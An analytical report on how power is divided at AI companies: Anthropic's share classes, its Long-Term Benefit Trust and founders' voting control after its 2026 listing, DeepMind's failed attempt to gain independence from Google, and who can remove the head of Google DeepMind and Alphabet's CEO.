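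The trustees may have had more influence in private. Kahn reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. Outsiders would probably never hear about a plan that Amodei dropped after talking with Shah. But in a discussion of AI Lab Watch's criticism, one reader argued that few boards are very effective and that people should expect bodies like the Trust to be mediocre until they see significant evidence to the contrary.

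Kreps's empty seat is some evidence that the trustees did not seriously distrust Amodei. As far as the public documents show, they could have filled it at any time after May 2026 and regained a majority of the sitting directors. By late October they had not filled it, even though Amodei could break tied votes and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

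## Anthropic as a listed company: the founders' votes and the Trust's directors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote, while the Trust kept the right to choose four of the seven directors. Those four could probably dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive without the founders' consent, but they could not remove him from the board, where his seat depends on the founders' votes.

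Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Their shares gave them very little say in running the company.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which pay their holders nothing.

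| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust, which owns the only share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
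| F | Founder LLC, which owns the only share | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The Trust has no vote on shareholder proposals or on Amodei's board seat. Founder LLC has no vote on the Trust's four directors, but on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, the single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. Lichtenberg cites Anthropic's warning that Class A holders' votes will usually not affect the result.

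The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 percent of Anthropic, and the seven together own about a tenth. Issuing more stock would shrink those percentages but not the 50.1 percent.

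Amazon and Google could not use their Class N shares to support or oppose Amodei. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A shares and gain votes, but the 49.9 percent limit still applies.

### Dismissing Amodei

The board can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as at an ordinary Delaware corporation. The share-class summary in Anthropic's registration statement includes no requirement for a special majority or the founders' consent, although the full charter or bylaws could add conditions.

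If all seven directors vote, dismissing Amodei takes four votes, which is the number of directors the Trust can appoint. Those four could dismiss him even if he, his sister Daniela and the third director elected by shareholders all voted against it, but they would have to be unanimous. If one of them sided with Amodei, the motion would fail even if he left the room, because three votes out of six are not a majority.

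If the Trust's fourth seat is still empty, as it was in late October, its three directors would probably need support from Daniela Amodei or the third shareholder-elected director. The trustees could avoid this by filling the seat.

The person in that third seat could give the Trust's directors a spare vote, but the founders choose that person. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story, describes a draft of the filing that did not yet name anyone for the seat. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock filled a seat of their own.

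The rule that lets the chief executive break tied board votes would not protect Amodei, even if it stayed in force after the listing. A full board of seven cannot tie if everyone votes, and his conflict of interest would bar him from casting a second vote anyway.

Like Ines Moss at Tern, Amodei would remain a director after his dismissal. Only the shareholders who fill his seat can remove him without cause, and Founder LLC has most of their votes. He could attend the meeting that chose his successor. If his sister and the third director supported him, he could get his job back by persuading just one of the Trust's four directors to change their mind. The trustees could respond by replacing that director.

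Amodei might also keep his vote within Founder LLC if he were dismissed. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan. Dismissal for misconduct might therefore end his membership, while dismissal without cause apparently would not. That would give Anthropic's directors a reason to state and document their case, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

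If the board decides whether there was cause, the Trust's directors could use a dismissal to change who is in the group that controls the general vote. If the other founders decide, they could keep Amodei in Founder LLC whatever the board concluded.

### Would a dismissal last?

The Trust's directors are better placed to organize than OpenAI's were. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that Reed Hastings is the lead independent director and that Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust put all three on the board. Directors in these positions can question executives and meet without management as part of their normal work, so they could investigate a problem without immediately revealing that they were considering a dismissal.

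The directors would still face a close group of founders who hold important jobs throughout the company. Daniela Amodei is its president, Tom Brown runs its computing and Christopher Olah leads important research. The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. If the board removed the chief executive and the other six founders resigned in protest, it would have to replace much of Anthropic's leadership as well.

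Anthropic's suppliers could also make dismissing its chief executive expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has kept confidential. If customers left during a leadership fight, the company might miss those targets when it most needed cash. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. There is no evidence that either company would oppose a dismissal, and a successor who kept the staff and customers would give them little reason to.

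### Four founders out of seven

A majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei does not control it personally. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. The group leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic often calls a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

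Amodei therefore needs three allies. If his sister is one, he needs two of the other five. Any four members who opposed him could cast the whole 50.1 percent against him, even if every public investor wanted him to stay.

Those four could remove Amodei from the board and elect somebody else. He would also lose the tie-breaking vote, if that rule still exists, because only a chief executive who is also a director has it. But they could not dismiss him as chief executive on their own, because even if they filled all three of the founders' seats with his opponents, they would still need one of the Trust's directors to vote with them.

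The seven founders can also deadlock, for example if one abstains and the others split three to three. Without a majority of founders, the Class F votes generally follow the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes went against Amodei, 60 percent of the Class F votes would too, and he would lose 60 to 40.

A founder who did not want to vote against Amodei openly could therefore abstain and let public investors decide. Amodei would have some advantage in that vote. The founders hold at least a tenth of the Class A shares, and Rijo found that two charities have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. These votes make no difference as long as four founders agree.

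Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave, unless successors replace them. The Amodei siblings need two allies to direct the Class F share if there are seven members, one if there are five, and none if there are three.

### When the founders' control ends

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC, so at least five would have to leave first. But the draft that Reuters saw counted founders "or their successors", and Dina reports that each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors. If successors count the same as founders, the share could outlast all seven founders, and investors would not know in advance who would control most of their company's votes.

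Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic "indefinitely" through their Class F share, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. After the Class F share disappears, the Class A holders will elect the directors that the Trust does not choose. They will not be able to replace those directors all at once, because the board will then have three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term.

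These staggered terms will slow down a hostile investor, but they will also protect a chief executive's board seat. Shareholders can normally remove directors with such terms only for cause, so a future chief executive who had just won a board election could stay a director for nearly three years against the wishes of most shareholders. The board could still dismiss that person as chief executive.

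The change's effect on the Trust is less clear. If the staggered terms also cover the directors the Trust elects, and the charter does not preserve the Trust's right to remove them without cause, the trustees could have to wait years to replace a director who refused to act. But Anthropic says the Trust has the power to "elect and remove" directors and mentions no such limit, which suggests that the trustees will be able to act sooner.

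Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. However, these would be a weak substitute for the Trust, because a PBC's directors have so much freedom in balancing its purpose against profit.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This may be the biggest limit on the trustees' power, but Mowshowitz does not say how many votes they would need or what overruling the Trust would involve.

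The Class E shares probably give employees their role in the mechanism. A month before the public filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says the class carries votes on specified protections. Both descriptions are consistent with employees settling a dispute between the founders and the Trust over the Trust's powers, but neither confirms this.

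The founders and employees probably cannot use such a vote to reverse a board decision like dismissing a chief executive. Shareholders do not normally make those decisions, and under Delaware law only the Trust can remove its directors without cause. An override would more likely change the Trust's powers or end the Trust.

It would be hard to do either by changing the charter. Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the Trust, which chooses most of the board, would normally have to approve any loss of its special rights. Amending the agreement that governs the Trust is more promising, because a large enough majority of shareholders may be able to do it without the trustees' consent.

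AI Lab Watch found an 85 percent threshold in an earlier charter. If that threshold applied today and included the Class F votes, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of all Class A votes. But Anthropic wrote that rule before the Class E and Class F shares existed, and may have replaced it.

If ending the Trust requires at least a majority of the general vote, investors could not do it without Founder LLC's votes. The founders' votes would therefore protect the trustees from investors who wanted to abolish the Trust to increase profits, but they would also make the Trust's survival depend partly on the people it is supposed to check. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that the founders cannot change it alone.

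The exact rules should be in the charter and the trust agreement. The required majority would show whether employees are a real obstacle to the founders or could easily be persuaded by them. In early October loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and later that month the company published it and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement.

If employees do have the deciding vote, a dispute over Amodei could resemble the one over Altman at OpenAI. OpenAI's employees had no formal say and could only threaten to leave, but Anthropic's might be able to support Amodei by voting to weaken the Trust. According to Rijo, they would lose their Class E shares, and therefore this vote, if they followed him to a competitor.

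A formal override would probably take longer than the revolt at OpenAI. Four directors can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting, but a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange. Unless employees left first, the directors would have that time to explain their decision to them.

### What the Trust can block

loops and the Trust's designers describe a way for the trustees to stop some major decisions, yet Popular AI points out that Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be correct, because the trustees act through the directors they choose.

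The advance notice that Morley and colleagues describe gives the trustees time to ask their directors to vote against a plan. The charter in force before the listing required this notice for the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as well as for large transfers of shares, according to loops.

Suppose Amodei wanted to transfer a powerful model to another company and the trustees objected. The trustees could not cancel the deal themselves, but their four directors could stop it by four votes to three if all four sided with the trustees. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director with somebody who shared their view, as long as they did so before the deal closed.

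The directors must also use their own judgment. They owe their duties to Anthropic and its shareholders, within the balance that the law requires of a PBC, and the trustees cannot give them orders. A director who knows that the Trust can replace them may take its advice seriously, but the power to replace directors works best on large decisions that the trustees hear about in advance. It is much less useful for supervising the many smaller choices that executives make each day.

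### The controlled-company exemption

Most companies on Nasdaq must leave the selection of director candidates to independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company, a status that KSL attributes to the Trust's power over the board. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

This looks bad because she is the chief executive's sister, reports to him as president and already chairs the board. It is also slightly odd that the Trust, which exists partly to provide independent oversight, has made it easier for an executive to sit on the committee.

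The practical effect is probably modest, because the trustees fill four seats whatever the committee recommends, and Founder LLC could elect its preferred candidates to the other three anyway. But nominating committees often have other duties, such as reviewing directors' performance or proposing changes to the board's rules, and Daniela Amodei could influence that work in her brother's favor.

### Protection from investors, or entrenchment?

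Founder control is meant to let Anthropic make decisions that cost its investors money. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic says it chose not to build some commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cybersecurity. Without founder control, investors who disliked such choices might elect directors who promised to reverse them.

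A takeover could be harder to resist. Ortutay (2026) interviewed Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have violated their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. A PBC's directors have more freedom to refuse.

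But Anthropic already had that freedom, and the Trust's four seats would keep a bidder from taking over the board even without the founders' Class F share. The share mainly adds control over the other three seats and over shareholder votes. It may be most useful against investors who want to dismantle the Trust, if the trust agreement lets shareholders do that.

Anthropic's arrangement also spreads power more widely than some other founder-controlled companies do. Reuters contrasts it with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk. No Anthropic founder can use the Class F share alone, and Amodei needs three others to agree with him. This is an advantage, though a weaker one if the seven founders nearly always agree.

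The main argument against founder control is that it separates power from its financial consequences. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. If they did so today, they would together own about 2 percent of the company and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away up to 98 percent without losing a say over that 50.1 percent. Giving away their stock would reduce the founders' incentive to chase profits recklessly, but they would also lose less if their decisions damaged the company.

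Founder control also blocks investors who want more caution. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over such concerns. At Anthropic, a shareholder proposal for stricter safety testing would fail if four founders opposed it, even if every other investor voted in favor.

Public-benefit status does little to resolve this. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with making money.

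The case for founder control is therefore stronger as a defense against short-term investors than as a way to supervise Amodei, since he and his sister are two of the seven people it protects. The Trust can still have him dismissed, but the founders' votes make it easier for him to stay on the board and try to come back. Nobody appears to have tested either group's power against him since the listing.

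## DeepMind's failed bid for independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised the founders that an ethics board would control the most powerful AI they might build. The board seems to have met once. The founders then spent years trying to turn DeepMind into a separate organization with outside directors, until Google ended the talks in April 2021. They mainly wanted a body that could overrule Google, not DeepMind's own chief executive.

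### The promise of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, by which they meant AI as capable as a person across a broad range of tasks. Facebook and Google both tried to buy the company. According to the journalist Parmy Olson in *Supremacy* (2025), Hassabis had two conditions: DeepMind's technology must never serve military purposes, and an ethics board must oversee any AGI that DeepMind created. Facebook offered considerably more money than Google but balked at the ethics board. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, accepted it after months of tense negotiation.

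It is unclear what became of the military condition. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement backed the ethics board. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that senior London barristers drafted it and both companies signed it. The agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology once it existed, and DeepMind intended it to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that DeepMind had "solid legal backing" to keep control.

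In principle, this was a large concession for a parent company. Olson writes that Page knew the board would make AGI harder to profit from, but that his idealism outweighed this concern. Google gave up little at the time, however, because nobody had built AGI. Hassabis told employees they could do it within five years, but Google could benefit from DeepMind's other work in the meantime.

The deal also left the board without members, whom Hassabis and Suleyman planned to choose later. It left room for Google and DeepMind to disagree about whether a particular system counted as AGI. Some early press coverage described a broader role for the board. techyes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots* repeats a report by The Information that the board would make rules for what Google could do with DeepMind's technology, with no mention of AGI.

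### One meeting at SpaceX

Senior people at DeepMind publicly confirmed that the board existed and cited it as evidence that the company was a leader on ethics, but they would not name its members or confirm that it had met. The Guardian asked several times and got one answer on the record, according to *deep mind* (2018), a repost of the newspaper's article.

Olson has since named the people who attended the first meeting, about a year after the sale, at the California headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX:

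- Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman from DeepMind
- Page, Sundar Pichai and the legal chief Kent Walker from Google
- Musk
- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn
- Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher
- Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research

If all ten had a vote, DeepMind's founders would have needed support from three of the four outsiders to outvote Google. Two of the four already had ties to the founders. Dayan had worked with Hassabis, and Musk had invested early in DeepMind.

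The meeting went smoothly, but soon afterward Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It said that some members had conflicts of interest, citing Musk's plans to support other AI projects, and that such a board was legally impossible. Olson reports that some board members found these arguments absurd and suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a lucrative technology.

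Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a later history of DeepMind, makes the first argument more plausible. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby on how Musk and Hoffman used what they had heard at the meeting. Both men helped fund OpenAI when it launched in December 2015. A board that discusses a company's most sensitive research can hardly include people who are about to finance a competitor. Still, Google could have replaced the two men and kept the board. The legal argument is harder to accept, since Google had signed the agreement only about a year earlier.

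In 2019 a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the Ethics Board, as if it still existed. In Olson's account, Google had given up on the board years before. Both accounts could be right if Google stopped the meetings but didn't cancel the contract, since the contract would matter only once somebody built AGI. Hodson's sources may also have wanted to emphasize DeepMind's legal protection while DeepMind was still negotiating with Google. The contract would help settle this, but neither company has published it. There seems to be no public record of the board approving, delaying or forbidding anything.

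### Plans for a separate organization

Hassabis and Suleyman were angry and complained to Google's leaders, who offered them a different kind of protection. Google was preparing to reorganize under a new parent company, Alphabet, and executives told the founders that its units would operate autonomously, with their own budgets, accounts and boards, and even outside investors. The founders repeatedly raised the subject with Page and others for about a year and a half, but the reorganization brought no concrete plan to make DeepMind legally more independent.

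Olson thinks Google probably never intended to give DeepMind real autonomy. Google's share price had stalled, and moving unprofitable ventures into separate units would make its advertising business look better to investors. That would explain why Google created Alphabet, but it doesn't show that Page was insincere when he discussed DeepMind's future.

The founders eventually wanted to leave Google's control altogether. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes Olson's reporting for the Wall Street Journal. In an interview, *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson describes a plan for a "global interest corporation", something like a charity or a United Nations agency. An ethics board of prominent outsiders would have governed it if DeepMind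 ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the United Nations and universities, and some of those it approached agreed to serve.

Google and DeepMind never published detailed terms, but each form would normally divide control in a different way.

| Form | What DeepMind would gain | What Google would normally keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board under the 2014 contract | A panel that includes its founders and controls AGI | Ownership of DeepMind, and power over its budget and managers |
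| Separate company within Alphabet | Its own board, budget and accounts | The shares, and therefore the power to replace the board |
| Partial spin-out | Other shareholders besides Google | A stake, and control of the board if it has most of the votes |
| Nonprofit-style organization | A board that no shareholder can replace | Whatever a contract gives it, such as a license to use the technology |

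Only the last form would reliably have stopped Google from replacing DeepMind's leaders. Even then, Google could have kept much influence by contract, especially if it remained DeepMind's main funder. A funding agreement that Google could cancel on short notice might have given it almost as much influence as a vote on the board.

### How the talks ended

While the negotiations continued, Google took over part of DeepMind's business. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to develop Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient got worse. By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google created its own health division. The announcement that it would absorb DeepMind Health came five days later, and partner hospitals got three days' notice.

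Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and none would without the hospitals' consent. It also said everyone had agreed to combine the two teams. But Hodson reports that DeepMind seemed to have had little warning and that the takeover angered employees in the health team.

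In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks about independence were over. Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal in May. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, techyes' retelling of her report, says the founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense because it had put so much money into DeepMind.

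Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a committee of mostly senior Google executives, would now oversee DeepMind's work. This was nearly the opposite of the 2014 arrangement, through which the founders had wanted outsiders to review what Google did with their research.

Olson's accounts of how the bid ended differ slightly. The 2021 report described a request that Google rejected. Her later summary of the book, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, says that Hassabis had persuaded Google to let DeepMind spin out, which would mean that Google changed its mind. DeepMind said only, in 2021, that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and was happy with its "operational autonomy".

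The phrase "within the Alphabet group" fits poorly with a plan to break away. DeepMind is unlikely to have recruited former politicians for a board if it was only exploring ideas, but their willingness to serve doesn't show how firmly Google had committed itself. A signed term sheet or minutes from Alphabet's board would show whether Google broke an agreement or just let a negotiation lapse.

### Why Google could refuse

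DeepMind could not cover its own costs. In 2017 it lost £282 million, and the £54 million it billed other Alphabet companies covered only about a quarter of its spending on staff. By 2019 its annual loss was £477 million, or about $660 million, which was more than the roughly $600 million Google had paid for the company.

An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to cover losses of that size for years. Few investors could afford to, and those who could would probably have wanted some control in return. If Google had kept paying, it would have been financing a laboratory that might refuse to share its most valuable invention. Google executives had repeatedly said that the company's future lay in AI, so they had good commercial reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. They also had duties to shareholders, who might reasonably object to giving away a laboratory they had funded.

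Google could also have argued that independence would make DeepMind less accountable. Alphabet's directors formally answer to its shareholders, while a nonprofit's directors might have chosen their own successors and answered to almost nobody. This argument is weakened by the fact that Google's founders hold most of Alphabet's votes, which leaves ordinary shareholders with little power. But DeepMind would still have had to explain why eminent people chosen with its own founders' help deserved more trust than Alphabet's directors.

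The founders' main leverage was their staff. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his research program than to Google. Google preferred to have them at DeepMind rather than at Facebook or Apple. If Hassabis had left and taken the best researchers with him, Google would have owned a much less valuable company.

But such a threat was hard to make credible. Google owned DeepMind's code and supplied the computing power its researchers depended on. Moving everyone to Facebook would have put the research under another large company, which the founders were trying to avoid. Leaving too soon would also have cost them part of their payment from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the date for full payment by two years. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock at about £100 million, but judged he was unlikely to leave anyway, because he cared about money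 mostly as a means of doing his life's work.

That devotion to the work probably weakened his position more than the stock did. Google could give him more computers and researchers than almost anyone else, so leaving would have delayed the project he cared about most. Leaving was still possible, as Anthropic's founders had shown when they left OpenAI, although they also ended up depending on large technology companies for money and computing power.

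The founders had been in a much stronger bargaining position before they sold. In 2013 they still owned the company, had enough cash to continue and had two large buyers competing for it. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund the research by designing games. The founders could have insisted on named board members, a definition of AGI and a penalty if Google abandoned the arrangement. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust while they still ran an independent company, and its powers did come into force.

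### Would independence have restrained Hassabis?

The 2014 board would have been a weak check on DeepMind's own leaders. Hassabis and Suleyman intended to choose its members, the founders apparently sat on it, and it had authority over a technology but not over anyone's job. It might have stopped Hassabis from releasing an AGI that the other members thought unsafe, but Google, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could already do that.

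The later plans could have constrained Hassabis more. If they allowed independent directors to dismiss the chief executive, he would have faced much the same formal power that OpenAI's board used against Sam Altman in 2023. Former politicians might also have been harder to intimidate than academics or startup founders. But they would have relied on Hassabis to explain the research, and the loyalty that gave him leverage over Google would also have given him leverage over them.

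DeepMind's treatment of another outside panel is not encouraging. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to scrutinize DeepMind Health. Mike Bracken, one of its members, quit in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. They also said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Even so, the panel apparently had no power to overrule DeepMind's leaders.

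Independence would also have ended Google's power to dismiss Hassabis, and Google was the only body that could certainly do so. The known terms of the 2014 deal did not take that power away. People who worried mainly about Google's pursuit of profit could reasonably accept the loss, but anyone worried about Hassabis's judgment would have needed to know who appointed the new directors and whether they could remove him.

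There is no sign that the ethics board tried to block anything, so it was never tested as a check on Google. Google's power over Hassabis was tested when he spent years seeking a different structure for DeepMind and Google refused. Google has not reversed that decision. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. The laboratory's current head reports directly to Pichai.

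## Who can remove or overrule the head of Google DeepMind today

Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 5, 2026, and Sundar Pichai can dismiss him without a vote. The head of DeepMind is therefore easier to remove than Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Pichai answers to Alphabet's ten directors, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold enough votes to replace all ten. If Page and Brin want to keep Pichai, his removal is unlikely to last.

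### Pichai's power over the laboratory

Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and is responsible for the Gemini models, the Gemini app, and research on the most advanced AI. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions for DeepMind (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Pichai can overrule him, so this must mean the final say within DeepMind.

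Demis Hassabis's new job, chair of Google DeepMind, is advisory, according to him and Pichai. Neither mentioned a board that supervises Kavukcuoglu, though the title might suggest one. Google also told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports.

Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California in 2025, and employers there can normally dismiss people without giving a reason. He has no seat on Alphabet's board. Removing Altman or Amodei requires several directors to identify others who support it, agree and hold a meeting, and either man could then use his board seat to try to return.

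Pichai also has milder options. In 2025 he gave Kavukcuoglu, then Hassabis's deputy, a second job as Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai. Four people told Cai that some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence in the following months, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's development. The day after Hassabis stepped aside, employees learned that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. DeepMind also competes with Google's cloud business for a limited supply of AI chips, so its head may have to give up a project for lack of chips even if nobody has forbidden it.

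Hassabis was harder to control than his place in the hierarchy suggests. Reuters (2025) interviewed people who portrayed him as a visionary scientist whose desire for control had sometimes worked against Google's interest in profit. He still kept his job for years. He had a Nobel Prize and the loyalty of many researchers, and Alphabet's shares fell 4 to 5 percent on the day he stepped aside. The departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on the same day probably caused some of that fall. Kavukcuoglu is less famous, so dismissing him would probably alarm investors less.

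### A check without a public mission

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation, and it has no nonprofit parent. Pichai can dismiss the head of DeepMind either for taking risks with public safety or for being too careful.

Most of the pressure in 2026 was to move faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months late when Hassabis stepped aside, and Pichai told employees that "we have to accelerate all this work". Cai says Kavukcuoglu has a reputation within Google for paying more attention to commercial uses of AI. Dean, who left to start a public benefit corporation, told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that might not be in its purest financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

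Alphabet's directors can still take safety seriously, because a disaster could cost shareholders a lot of money. In October 2025 they set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, which helps the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, all of which a dangerous model could create. But because Alphabet's charter has no public purpose, harm to the public matters to the directors mainly if it hurts Alphabet, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

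### How two people outvote everyone else

Alphabet has three classes of stock. The figures below are approximate and date from its annual meeting in June 2026.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 billion | 1 | 5.8 billion | 41.1% |
| B | 836 million | 10 | 8.4 billion | 58.9% |
| C | 5.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Page and Brin own most of Alphabet's Class B stock, which makes up only 6.9 percent of the company's shares. Together they control 52.7 percent of the vote, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

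In practice their margin is larger, because some shareholders don't vote. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* state that directors need a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. In June, holders of 91.3 percent of the votes took part, which gave Page and Brin nearly 58 percent of the votes present.

Each founder holds roughly a quarter of the vote, so if they disagreed about Pichai, either would need about half of the remaining votes to win. Large investment funds, which have almost no power while the founders agree, would then matter a great deal.

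The founders could also lose their majority by selling shares. When a Class B share is sold, it normally becomes a Class A share and loses nine of its ten votes. Assuming all their votes come from Class B, Page and Brin have about 750 million of these shares, and selling around 70 million would reduce them to half of the total vote. They can avoid this by selling Class C shares, which have no votes. Alphabet can also pay employees in Class C stock without weakening the founders' control.

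Other shareholders have repeatedly tried to change this. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces a proposal that asked the board to move to one vote per share, within seven years or another period the board could justify. If all three classes had equal votes today, Page and Brin's Class B shares would carry about 6 percent of the vote, plus the votes from any Class C shares they own.

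According to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), the 2023 version of the proposal received 3.94 billion votes in favor and 8.87 billion against, or 30.8 percent support. Support was again about 31 percent in June 2026, but would have been an estimated 96 percent without the insiders' votes. Even if the proposal had passed, it would only have been a request to the board.

### Who could remove Pichai against the founders' wishes?

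Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai, at least for a while. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors:

- Page, Brin and Pichai
- John Hennessy, the board's chair and a former president of Stanford University
- Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer and biochemist at the California Institute of Technology
- Marty Chávez, a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street
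- John Doerr, chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins
- Roger Ferguson, chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners
- Ram Shriram, who runs the investment firm Sherpalo Ventures
- Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce

Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent, all except Page, Brin and Pichai. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, dismissing Pichai takes six votes if all ten directors take part, so the seven independent directors could dismiss him even if he and both founders opposed it. If Pichai did not take part, five of the nine remaining votes would be enough.

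But Page and Brin could undo the decision. Alphabet's shareholders elect every director each year and can remove directors with or without cause. The two founders could replace the directors who had voted against Pichai by the next annual meeting at the latest, and the new board could rehire him. Unlike Altman's supporters in 2023, they would not need the directors' agreement or a staff revolt.

The independent directors might still keep Pichai out in some circumstances. If they had found serious misconduct and published the evidence, the founders might not want to be responsible for bringing him back. He might also have taken another job before the next annual meeting, or his successor might have done well enough to keep the position. All of this depends on Page and Brin changing their minds or losing interest, so anyone who wants to remove Pichai would probably do best to approach them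 first.

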